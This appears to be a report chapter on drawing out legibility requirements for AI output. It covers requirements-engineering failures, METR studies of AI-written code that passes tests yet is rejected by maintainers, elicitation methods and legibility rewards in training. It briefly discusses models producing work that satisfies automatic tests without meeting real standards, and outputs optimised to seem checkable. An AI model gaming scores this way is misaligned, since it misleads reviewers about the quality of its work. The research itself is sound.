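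Figures from the Standish Group, an American research firm, are much better known but have more serious problems. In its first Chaos Report, in 1994, the group reported that about 16% of software projects succeeded, and it ranked incomplete requirements first among the reasons for cancelled projects. Kalinowski and colleagues say the survey has "serious design flaws" and cite a 2010 critique by Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef.

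Eveleens and Verhoef objected mainly to Standish's definition of success, which required a project to finish on time and on budget with all the features originally specified. A team that estimates 100 days and takes 101 misses this standard, while a team that cautiously estimates 200 days for the same work and takes 190 meets it. The figures thus partly measure how well, or how cautiously, people estimate. The definition is especially unsuitable for studying unstated needs, because a project can deliver unreadable output on time and still count as a success if nobody specified that the output should be readable.

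### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

Inquiries into failed projects can avoid some of these problems because investigators read the documents and question many of the people involved. One of the best-known inquiries examined the London Ambulance Service, which on 26 October 1992 began relying on a computer system to choose an ambulance for each emergency. Until then, control room staff had written calls on paper forms, picked out duplicates and chosen ambulances themselves. Over the next two days, ambulances arrived late and worried callers rang again, adding to the load. On 4 November, a small programming error crashed the system, and the backup failed to take over.

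South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concludes that on the first two days the computer did what its designers had intended. The fault was in the design, which needed almost perfect information about every ambulance's location and status. The project team had not appreciated what would happen with anything less. The service had 305 emergency ambulances, so if only 2% of the records were wrong, the computer would have had incorrect information about six of them at any moment. In Michael Jackson's terms, the team had relied on a false environment assertion.

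Ambulance crews could probably have warned the team. They supplied much of the system's information by pressing buttons in their vehicles, and the system depended on them to press the right buttons in the right order at the right time. But a contract analyst had written most of the specification with help from the service's systems manager, and the crews had little say in it or in the new working method that came with it. The specification was very detailed and precise, so readers could not have guessed from its length that the crews' knowledge was missing. The inquiry team found no evidence that anyone had formally signed it off.

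The crews seem to have stayed silent because relations with managers were poor after a damaging national pay dispute, rather than because they thought their needs too obvious to mention. Consultation had also run into difficulties. Managers invited union representatives to work on the specification, but few crew members became involved. Better interviewing would have helped only if the crews had been willing to talk.

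Some concerns were stated openly but dismissed. Most of the potential suppliers raised concerns about the deadline of January 1992, and the project team told them it was not negotiable. Managers also ignored or rejected advice from many outside sources that the timetable was too tight and the requirements too risky. Under the health authority's purchasing rules, buyers had to accept the lowest tender unless they had good reason not to, and they had little guidance on judging quality. The contract went to a small software company that had never built a similar system. This supports the view that only what can be scored gets into an objective, because price was easy to compare and suitability was not.

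Legibility played at most a small part. The control room staff lost their paper backup, and with it the records they could have used to check the computer's choices. On 26 October managers also decided to use only the computer's allocations, although they knew these were not always right. Both changes made errors harder to catch. But clearer screens would not have corrected the vehicle locations, made the software ready or repaired the backup.

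### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter is an example of a requirement that people wrote down but did not enforce. NASA launched the spacecraft in December 1998 to study Martian weather and lost contact with it the following September as it entered orbit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was a ground program that gave thruster figures in pound-force seconds, although the project's software interface specification, which defined the file's format, required newton-seconds.

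One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons. If a thruster gave the spacecraft a push of 10 newton-seconds, the program recorded about 2.25, the correct number of pound-force seconds, and the navigation software read this as 2.25 newton-seconds. The navigators therefore allowed for less than a quarter of each push. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the errors accumulated over a nine-month journey. The navigators meant the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point. Later calculations put the actual height at 57 km, well below the 80 km the board considered the minimum for survival.

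The requirement was already in the specification, so more interviews would not have saved the spacecraft. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) says that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, and that investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. The navigators assumed the figures were in metric units because the specification required it, so having the requirement in writing may even have made the error harder to notice.

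Within about a week of starting to use the thruster files in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with them. They tried to sort out the discrepancies by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems, and the discrepancies were not resolved. Shortly before the spacecraft reached Mars, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but had not prepared for one and did not carry it out.

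The case is more relevant to legibility than the ambulance system is. A figure in the wrong unit looks like any other, so a person could read the thruster file easily and still miss the mistake without something to compare the figures with. The spacecraft had been calculating its own changes in velocity in the correct units and sending them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. For the same reason, a tax inspector may find a draft assessment easier to check if it shows last year's figure beside this year's, even if the wording is no clearer.

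### Needs that people stated and others ignored

The two inquiries make it possible to separate needs that nobody voiced from needs that somebody voiced to no effect:

| Need | What happened to it | Could interviews have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatch method that suited ambulance crews | The project team hardly consulted the crews | Probably |
| A dispatch system that could cope with wrong vehicle locations | The project team underestimated the danger | Perhaps, from crews and control room staff |
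| A realistic timetable for the dispatch system | Suppliers and advisers raised it, and managers refused to change it | No, the managers already knew |
| Metric units in the orbiter's thruster file | The specification required them, but programmers and testers did not follow it | No, it was already in writing |
| An explanation for the orbiter's odd navigation results | Navigators raised their doubts informally, and nobody resolved them | No, the navigators had already spoken up |

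Two famous disasters cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Inquiries also probably find more stated needs than unstated ones, because stated needs leave a record, such as a warning in a letter or a line in a specification. The orbiter's loss does show that stating a requirement precisely isn't enough. A developer makes much the same mistake as the orbiter's team if the specification asks for readable drafts but training and tests check only the final figure.

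### What AI practitioners say they need

Researchers began to ask AI teams similar questions in the late 2010s. Andreas Vogelsang and Markus Borg published interviews with four data scientists in 2019 and concluded that requirements engineers would have to understand data scientists' performance measures and watch for newer quality requirements such as explainability and freedom from discrimination. In 2021 Khan Mohammad Habibullah and Jennifer Horkoff interviewed ten practitioners about quality requirements for machine learning. A later article with Gregory Gay added a survey. They found that practitioners cared about many such requirements but had trouble defining and measuring them.

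The largest of these early studies grew out of NaPiRE. In 2023 Antonio Pedro Santos Alves, Marcos Kalinowski and colleagues reported 188 complete survey responses from 25 countries about machine-learning projects. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, often recording it in the interactive notebooks where they also wrote code. Explainability, model reliability and data quality were among the quality requirements respondents considered most. Their main difficulties included managing customers' expectations and matching requirements to the available data.

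These results count against the idea that AI teams never think about whether people can understand a system. But explainability is not the same as legibility, since a model can be explainable and still produce output that is hard to check. The researchers asking the questions were also interested in quality requirements, and respondents who agreed that explainability matters might never have raised it unprompted. If so, the surveys show only that people readily think of the need when asked.

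For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and recorded every value the papers used to justify or praise the work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, and generalization, efficiency and novelty were also very common. Values related to users' rights, including interpretability to users, were rare. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

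Nearly all the papers mentioned performance, although it is about as obvious a goal as a machine-learning paper can have. If researchers left goals out mainly because they were obvious, performance should have been among the first they omitted. The pattern fits better with the view that researchers include only goals they can score, such as accuracy. This is weak evidence about motives, however, because researchers write papers to persuade reviewers, and may care about readable output without thinking it would help get a paper accepted.

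All of this work is now mainly of historical interest because it describes teams that mostly built models to classify or predict, before language models wrote much of the world's code. Some of the more useful recent studies examine what people write and accept, and rely less on interviews. Yang and colleagues examined developers' prompts in 2025, and other researchers have examined reviews of AI-written code.

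### Code that passes its tests

A maintainer who reviews a proposed change has requirements beyond working code, and the description of the task often leaves them out. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete them. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge:

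| Fault | Share of the 4 attempts that passed the tests | Share of the 11 attempts that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Errors of formatting, style checks or data types | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The faults outside the main function were about as common in passing code as in failing code, although four attempts are too few to conclude much from. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on the whole task.

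In one task, a maintainer asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The maintainer specified the function's name, inputs and behaviour and linked to a related part of the project, but did not mention documentation, tests or formatting. The model had to work out those requirements for itself. The project was well documented and had plenty of finished code to imitate, so the requirements were not hidden in the way that the ambulance crews' knowledge was, and a human newcomer would be expected to look for them.

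The 2025 study gives only a rough idea of how often legibility was the problem. Its last category included code that was difficult to read, but also code that was verbose, brittle or difficult to maintain. Nine of the 15 attempts had a fault in that category, so at most nine had code that fit its "difficult to read" description, and the number could be much lower. Poor documentation may also make code harder to check, but missing tests are not a legibility problem.

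METR improved on this method in its 2026 study, in which maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The reviewers worked on three well-known projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the benchmark's automatic tests judged its work, but when the maintainers judged it, the model reached that success rate only on tasks that take about eight minutes. METR considers the gap reliable but the exact times rough.

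Reviewers gave only one main reason for each rejection, so legibility is hard to isolate. If a change was both wrong and hard to read, a reviewer would probably have recorded only that it was wrong. A change rejected for poor quality may have broken a project's conventions in ways that would not bother a reader. The reviewers also noted how long each review took, which is a better measure of legibility than any of their reasons, although a slow review may only mean that the problem was difficult.

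The best evidence of unstated standards is that the reviewers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. They rated about 85% of these changes as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was over finishing touches. If the projects had written down everything an acceptable change needs, reviewers should rarely have rejected code that a colleague had accepted. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because standards had risen since the merge, or because the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. But some of it probably reflects personal judgement that nobody had put into words, and a model cannot reliably meet a standard that the maintainers disagree about.

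Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests accompanying an open-source change are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. The original requests were also written for people who could discuss them, often at length, so important details may appear only in the conversation. METR looked for good code that the tests had rejected and found it in one of 27 tasks. That suggests the problem was small in its sample, but METR had not chosen the tasks at random.

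Models have improved since these studies. METR says documentation and tidy code could matter less when AI systems do most of the maintenance, but thinks this unlikely because these qualities help any large project. If it did happen, code that only another model could follow might be acceptable in projects where people no longer expected to read it.

Contributors could learn a project's unstated standards from feedback, but reviewers often don't explain what they want. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers of open-source projects had labelled as low-quality AI output. The number of these changes rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, usually without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from build failures to the intuition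 that a change "looks AI to me".

A maintainer with a long queue may stay silent because the faults are obvious or because explaining them would take longer than closing the request. Contributors disclosed their AI use in only 14% of cases, which may also have made maintainers less willing to help. Whatever the cause, the contributor learns that the change was unwelcome but not whether it was wrong, unnecessary or too hard to read.

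## Methods for drawing out a legibility requirement

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The developer lists 50 facts from each patient's record and rewards the model for the share its draft includes. A draft with all 50 facts scores 100%, whether it puts the patient's new medicines at the top or halfway down a page of laboratory results. The hospital never asked for medicines to be easy to find, because its doctors had always written summaries that made them easy to find.

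To turn "make it readable" into something a developer can build and test, the hospital has to know who reads the summary, what decision they make with it, how long they have, and which error they must catch. Few doctors could answer all of these questions immediately. Requirements engineers have several methods for getting the answers, and each tends to miss something different.

### Interviews that follow up puzzling remarks

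Most elicitation starts with an interview. Zowghi and Coulin (2005) warn in *Requirements Elicitation: A Survey of Techniques, Approaches, and Tools* that a free conversation can neglect whole topics, while a fixed list of questions tends to limit new ideas. To get more out of a free conversation, Ferrari and colleagues suggest that the analyst let the customer talk and compare each remark with what she already understands about the requirements, the goals and the customer's field. If she can't interpret a remark, or it doesn't fit, she says so and asks about it.

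In one of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, a physician wanted software to help general practitioners diagnose patients with skin symptoms. He first said the problem was unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, but later complained that general practitioners prescribed antihistamines to people who needed antibiotics. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise conditions that could be severe. Neither of them had known this at the start. The researchers collected 232 ambiguous remarks in all. By their own count, 91% of the remarks made by software engineers playing customers revealed something that had gone unsaid.

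A doctor at the hospital might say that summaries should be "clear about medicines". The analyst knows that the model already lists every medicine, so she is puzzled and asks what is unclear. He explains that he needs to see which medicines changed during the stay. She asked because the remark puzzled her, but she could misread another remark without noticing. It is therefore safer to ask which summary was unclear and what went wrong whenever somebody uses a word like "clear" or "readable", even if the meaning seems plain.

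### Asking why

Laddering continues from an answer like the doctor's. The interviewer asks why it matters, asks the same about the reply, and arranges the replies from particular features up to general aims. The doctor's ladder might be:

1. He wants the changed medicines listed first.
2. He has to know what the patient should be taking now.
3. Patients sometimes come back at night, and he has to prescribe before he can reach the team that treated them.
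4. A medicine that the team stopped can stay on the list by mistake, and he might restart it.

The analyst now has a reader, a decision and an error. If she asks how long he has, he might guess a minute. If she asked "why" again, he would probably say "patient safety", which is true but too general to test, so she should stop asking why once she has a decision and an error.

Zowghi and Coulin point out that laddering works only if people can express what they know and put it in a logical order. People can also invent sensible reasons for a habit whose real purpose they have forgotten. The doctor's figure of one minute is a guess from memory, so the analyst should check it by watching him.

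### Watching people work

In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues studied DNV, which inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 surveyors. Its developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and went on testing the software with them every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, three of them surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours with surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers.

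The surveyors worked differently from how they had described their work in interviews, where they had simplified and left out details. On board, they had to record faults during short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew measured the gas in a tank. DNV's application took too many taps for that, and its names for parts of a ship did not always make sense to the surveyors, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand. DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to preserve discussions of difficult problems, but surveyors used it for simple questions and telephoned colleagues about the difficult ones.

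The researchers also noticed readers the developers had not considered. A surveyor and a ship's captain would plan the day together over a drawing or checklist, sometimes on the surveyor's screen. Surveyors didn't mention these conversations because they thought they were irrelevant to developers.

DNV had earlier made its checklists less legible by moving them from paper to a digital system. The paper checklists marked new items in red, but the digital ones did not, so surveyors who knew most of the lists by heart had to search through menus for anything new. The lists were still correct and complete, so a score for factual coverage would not have changed. The hospital doctor who wants to see changed medicines first has much the same need as these surveyors.

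Observation is expensive. DNV's developers had asked to visit ships, but each visit would have meant travel, protective equipment and lost working time. People may also behave differently when watched, and an observer sees only what happens that day. An analyst could spend a week of nights with an on-call doctor without seeing a single wrong medicine. *Knowns and Unknowns* argues that a few days of observation could have saved developers many hours, but DNV had no comparable team against which to check this claim, and it helped to fund the research.

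While on site, the analyst can ask the doctor to think aloud as he reads a summary, although Zowghi and Coulin warn that people often leave out small steps they repeat all day. She can also try the job herself under his supervision. If she can't find the stopped medicine and he finds it at once, she can ask where he looked.

### Kano's paired questions and checklists

In 1984 the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues published a method that asks about every feature twice. How would you feel if the product had it, and how would you feel if it did not? People choose from the same five answers each time: I like it, I expect it, I don't mind, I can put up with it, or I dislike it. The two answers together put the feature in a class:

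| If the feature is present | If it is absent | Class | Possible example for a discharge summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect it, don't mind or put up with it | Dislike it | Must-be | Changed medicines are easy to find |
| Like it | Dislike it | Performance | The summary is quick to read |
| Like it | Expect it, don't mind or put up with it | Attractive | Each fact links to the patient's record |
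| Expect it, don't mind or put up with it | Expect it, don't mind or put up with it | Indifferent | The summary uses the hospital's typeface |
| Dislike it | Anything except "dislike it" | Reverse | The summary describes how the model chose its words |

The second question matters for legibility because people rarely get excited about something they take for granted. If the analyst asked doctors only how they would feel about changed medicines being easy to find, many would reply "I expect it". They might say "I like it" about links to the record, which would make the links look more important. Asking how they would feel without each feature corrects this, because doctors would dislike having to hunt for the medicines but could manage without the links.

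However, an analyst can only ask about features that someone has already thought of, so Kano's questions are better for sorting needs than for discovering them. The results can also hide differences between readers. If six of ten doctors class a feature as must-be and four don't care, the analyst should find out whether the six are the ones who work at night.

A checklist of qualities can suggest features that nobody has mentioned. For a discharge summary, it might include whether a reader can see what has changed, tell a confirmed diagnosis from a suspected one, trace a statement to the record, and notice when something is missing. Zowghi and Coulin consider questionnaires most useful as informal checklists like this, because people filling them in alone cannot ask what a question means or explore a new idea. A checklist also covers only what its author thought of, and people may be tempted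 to tick everything on a long one.

### Showing people a prototype

People who cannot say what they need may recognise it when they try to use something that lacks it. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it worked on a system that predicts cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The team wanted to find out what explanations would lead clinicians to trust the predictions. One researcher also spent 73 hours observing the clinicians. The requirement emerged in stages:

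1. The developers asked clinicians what explanations they needed. The clinicians could not say, and mock-ups did not help.
2. The developers built a working version that showed only a percentage. It agreed with the clinicians about the first infant, and nobody asked for anything more.
3. It gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked if she could see what the model had seen in the video.
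4. During three days of observation, the developers saw clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until all of them saw the same signs.
5. The developers added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. With the third infant, clinicians went to the last 30 seconds, where the risk was higher, and noticed a clenched fist.

The graph showed clinicians where to look, so they could compare the model's prediction with their own judgement, but it did not explain how the model worked. The developers had been looking for an explainability requirement, but clinicians wanted something closer to legibility. Several developers later said they had wanted technical explanations themselves and had assumed that clinicians would too.

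The hardest case was the eighth infant. The clinicians had judged the risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the system then put it at 76%. One clinician wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The study included only nine infants and three clinicians, so it cannot show that the graph improved diagnosis. The team was also allowed to show clinicians a prediction only after they had decided on treatment. Two of the authors took part in the project, and one of them, along with the hospital and the university, may profit from the system. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the model reasons as they do and give it too much weight. The case is therefore better evidence of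 what clinicians found useful than of whether the graph helped them catch errors.

The hospital could also make a prototype that is correct but deliberately hard to read. The analyst prepares two summaries for the same patient, each with all 50 facts. One lists the changed medicines first. The other is a single block of text that calls a medicine by its brand name in one place and its chemical name in another, and mentions near the end that the team stopped it. She asks a doctor to decide what to prescribe from the hard-to-read summary, watches where he gets stuck, and then gives him the clearer one. Both summaries score 100%, so missing facts can't explain his difficulty.

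The Norwegian team did not try a deliberately unreadable version, so the value of this step is a reasonable guess. An absurdly bad draft would teach the hospital little, so the analyst would do better to choose an unreadable example from real drafts that scored highly. She should also include cases in which something is wrong, because the clinicians had no questions when the prediction matched their own view. Zowghi and Coulin add that users can become attached to a prototype and resist alternatives, so she should show more than one good layout.

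### Which methods find the most

Few studies compare elicitation methods directly, and those on explainability are the closest to legibility. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared interviews, focus groups and an online survey at a large German IT consulting company. Employees said what they would like the company's personnel software to explain. Some first answered an open question and then went through a checklist of types of explanation:

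| Method | People | Different needs per person, open question only | Different needs per person, after the checklist | Different needs per hour of staff time, open question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| Focus group | 6 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Survey | 188 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

Another nine interviewees had the checklist from the start and named 11.7 needs on average, fewer than the people who had spoken freely first. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that seeing a checklist early narrows people's thinking. The checklist still helped when it came after the open interview. Nobody had mentioned security or privacy before seeing it, and three such needs came up afterward. Each group had only nine people, so some of the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

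The methods also found different needs. Of the 133 needs from interviews that used the late checklist, 105 appeared in neither the focus group nor the survey. A hospital that relied on one method would probably miss many needs. But the count gives equal weight to trivial wishes and dangerous omissions, and one person did most of the classifying.

Interviews worked well at the German company, while the Norwegian team got little by asking clinicians what they wanted. This is perhaps because the German employees already used the software and had a few minutes with it at the start of the session, while the clinicians had to imagine a kind of system they had never used. Obaidi and colleagues did not test observation or prototypes. For the hospital, this suggests letting doctors use some drafts before interviewing them.

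Companies don't necessarily choose the most productive methods. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies and found that meetings and workshops were the most popular techniques except in small projects. Focus groups, a similar method, produced the fewest needs per hour in the German study. Meetings also help people settle disagreements, a benefit that counting needs doesn't measure. Zowghi and Coulin advise against relying on meetings where there is a lot of internal politics. A junior doctor may not want to say in front of a consultant that the consultant's favourite layout is hard to follow.

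### Language models as interviewers

A language model could interview hundreds of doctors, far more than a hospital could shadow. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this idea with 388 people and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person spent five minutes conveying their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had made up. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

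Questions from the model led to better predictions than written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the researchers also took speed into account. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing instructions. In the email task, written instructions did slightly worse than no instructions at all. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A doctor's written rule for a good summary could similarly exclude summaries the doctor would accept, so an interviewer should test the rule on examples.

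Predicting a yes or no is easier than finding a need nobody has mentioned. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, had seven models interview a simulated customer about 101 websites. The customer, also a language model, began with a short request and held back a list of further requirements, which it revealed only if a question touched on them. The interviewer could ask one question at a time, for up to 20 turns:

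| Interviewer | Average turns | Unstated requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always used every turn and still found few requirements, so asking more questions is not enough. When the models reasoned before each question, they asked useful questions earlier, but most found no more requirements overall. The type of requirement mattered more. DeepSeek V3.2 found 48% of the requirements about how users interact with the site and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about visual style, and no other model did better on style.

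Visual style and legibility are different, but both concern how a system presents information, and an interviewer that asks only about functions and content will tend to miss them. A real customer could also be harder to interview than the simulated one, which had a complete list of its needs. Newer models may do better, and the models tested had no guidance on which subjects to cover.

Guidance seems to help. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes OntoAgent, an interviewer that follows a structured guide based on how experienced analysts conduct interviews. The guide sets the subjects to explore, and a language model words the questions. This increased the share of unstated requirements it found by up to 33%. For the hospital, the guide could include the reader, the decision, the time and the error, so the model would have to ask about each.

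Researchers can also use models to look for missing requirements without interviewing anyone. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract requirements from existing prompts, suggest ways a system might fail, and examine the mistakes in actual outputs. Three people then picked the requirements that seemed important. The hospital could do the same with a few hundred drafts and ask doctors to review the resulting list, although the doctors might then overlook requirements that aren't on it.

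Once the hospital has its list, it shouldn't necessarily put everything in the prompt, since models follow long lists less well. Yang and colleagues tried a method that leaves out requirements the model meets anyway. It improved results and made prompts 43% shorter. But when developers updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out. The hospital should therefore test every requirement after each update, including those not in the prompt.

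### What if everyone says yes?

Asking users whether they want a more readable summary may prove little, because anyone might say yes. Obaidi and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations, which earlier researchers called the "why-not mentality". When interviewers ask users whether they need an explanation, they tend to say yes because they see no harm in having one. But explanations can make software harder to use and add to people's mental effort. Researchers have tried to detect the need for explanations from biometric data instead, but so far the results have not been reliable.

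However, people don't always say yes. In the survey at the German company, 277 people finished, but only 188 gave usable answers. Some of the others wrote that they had no needs. The Norwegian clinicians asked for nothing when the prediction matched their own view. In both cases people had to come up with a need themselves, which takes more effort than agreeing with a suggestion. A survey in which 95% of doctors agree that summaries should be readable is weak evidence compared with a doctor's unprompted complaint that he nearly restarted the wrong medicine.

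The analyst can also ask people to choose between legibility and something else they value. She might show doctors two drafts for the same patient. Draft A has all 50 facts on two pages, and draft B has 44 facts on one page, with the changed medicines first. She asks which they would prefer at three in the morning, then repeats the question with 48, 40 and 36 facts in draft B. If doctors split evenly when draft B has 40 facts, the shorter, better-organised page is worth about ten facts to a typical doctor. Market researchers use a more elaborate version of this method, called conjoint analysis, to estimate what buyers would give up for each feature of a product.

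Such a choice can show that doctors value legibility enough to give something up for it, and roughly how much. A developer needs that figure to decide how heavily to weigh legibility against coverage. But Obaidi and colleagues did not test whether forced choices remove the why-not mentality. A doctor also cannot judge the loss of ten facts without knowing which ones they are, and the hospital should not allow some facts, such as allergies, to be traded away. The choice is also hypothetical, and people may prefer a neat page that doesn't help them. The analyst should therefore give doctors both kinds of draft with errors in them and record how many errors they catch.

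### Writing a fit criterion

Suzanne and James Robertson, who developed a widely used template for requirements, recommend giving each requirement a fit criterion, which is a measurement and threshold that show whether a system meets it. Palomares and colleagues, however, cite an earlier Swedish study in which eight of 22 product managers and project leaders always put numbers on quality requirements and 12 sometimes did.

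Without a criterion, a hospital that asks for "explanations" may get something that only looks helpful. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that several popular methods of highlighting what mattered to a prediction also highlight factors unrelated to the outcome. For example, a model might use a patient's age only to adjust a blood pressure reading, and a doctor who saw age highlighted could think that age itself predicted the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define the problem and the test of a correct explanation before they design a method. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the organisations that use them "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately", but it does not define how to measure that.

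For the on-call doctor, the interviews, the ladder and the observation might lead to the criterion that a doctor who has never met the patient must find a planted drug error within 60 seconds in at least 9 of 10 summaries. The doctor's decision determines which errors to plant. One summary might list a medicine that the team had stopped, and another might list penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it.

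The hospital also has to include correct summaries, because a doctor who rejected everything would find every error. It could allow doctors to reject no more than 1 in 10 of these. The test also has to be large enough. If doctors could find only 70% of the errors, they would still have about a 15% chance of passing a test with ten faulty summaries. With 100 faulty summaries and a threshold of 90, the chance is close to zero. Adding 100 correct summaries makes 200 in total, which ten doctors could read in 20 minutes each at a minute per summary.

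Doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they would on a busy night, so real performance may be worse. The hospital should run the same test on summaries its own doctors wrote. If readers catch only six in ten errors in those, a threshold of nine is ambitious, and a model that reached eight would still be an improvement. The hospital should also keep some types of error secret from the developer, who might otherwise design the summary around the ones in the test.

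If the drafts fail, listing the medicines the patient took before admission beside the current ones could help more than any rewording, because it would give the doctor something to compare a wrong dose with.

Other readers need different criteria:

| Reader | Decision | Time | Error that matters | Possible fit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call doctor | What to prescribe tonight | 60 seconds | A stopped medicine is still on the list | Finds the planted error in 9 of 10 faulty summaries and rejects no more than 1 in 10 correct ones |
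| Patient | What to take tomorrow and when to seek help | 10 minutes at home | She misreads which medicines to take | 9 of 10 patients can list tomorrow's medicines and name the symptom that should bring them back |
| Auditor | Whether the summary matches the record | 15 minutes, with the record open | A statement has no support in the record | Finds 9 of 10 planted unsupported statements and rejects no more than 1 in 20 supported ones |

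The patient's criterion measures what she understands, because she often has no way of knowing that a dose is wrong. A summary that meets one of these criteria may fail another. Doctors read standard abbreviations quickly, but many patients can't understand them. An auditor wants a reference to the record after every statement, which would slow the doctor down. The hospital could hide the references until someone asks for them and have the model write a separate page for patients. It would then need another criterion requiring both versions to list the same medicines at the same doses.

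## Can models be trained to be legible, and at what price?

A hospital can judge a finished model by a fit criterion, such as whether doctors find nine of ten planted errors within a minute. Training needs a faster score, because doctors can't read every attempt a model makes. Researchers have tried to get this score from weaker models, human ratings and the trained model itself. Training on some of these scores makes text easier for people to check, while training on others may only make it seem easier.

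### Three levels of measurement

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels at which researchers can evaluate interpretability, and the same levels work for legibility:

| Level | What happens | Example for discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | On-call doctors prescribe from the model's summaries |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Students look for a wrong dose in short, invented summaries |
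| Functionally grounded | A formal measure replaces people | A small language model looks for the wrong dose |

Tests with doctors give the best evidence but take the most time and money. A measure that needs no people is fast enough to use as a reward, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after tests with people have shown that it works. Even then, training may produce summaries that suit the small model but confuse a doctor, so a developer has to test with people again after training.

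### A weighted reward or a minimum level

A developer who has a legibility score can add it to the reward with a weight $\lambda$,

$$\text{maximize } \; c + \lambda r,$$

where $c$ is correctness and $r$ legibility, or can set a minimum level $r_0$:

$$\text{maximize } \; c \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \ge r_0.$$

In the earlier example, where $c^2 + r^2$ cannot exceed 100, a weight of 0.5 on legibility leads to a correctness of 8.94 and a legibility of 4.47. If readers need a legibility of at least 6, setting that as a minimum lowers correctness to 8. A weight sets how much correctness to give up for a gain in legibility, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will be legible enough. A minimum does guarantee this, though it doesn't limit how much correctness is lost. DeepSeek used a weighted sum for its language-consistency reward. A criterion like the hospital's is a minimum, because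 extra facts in a summary don't make up for a doctor missing a wrong dose.

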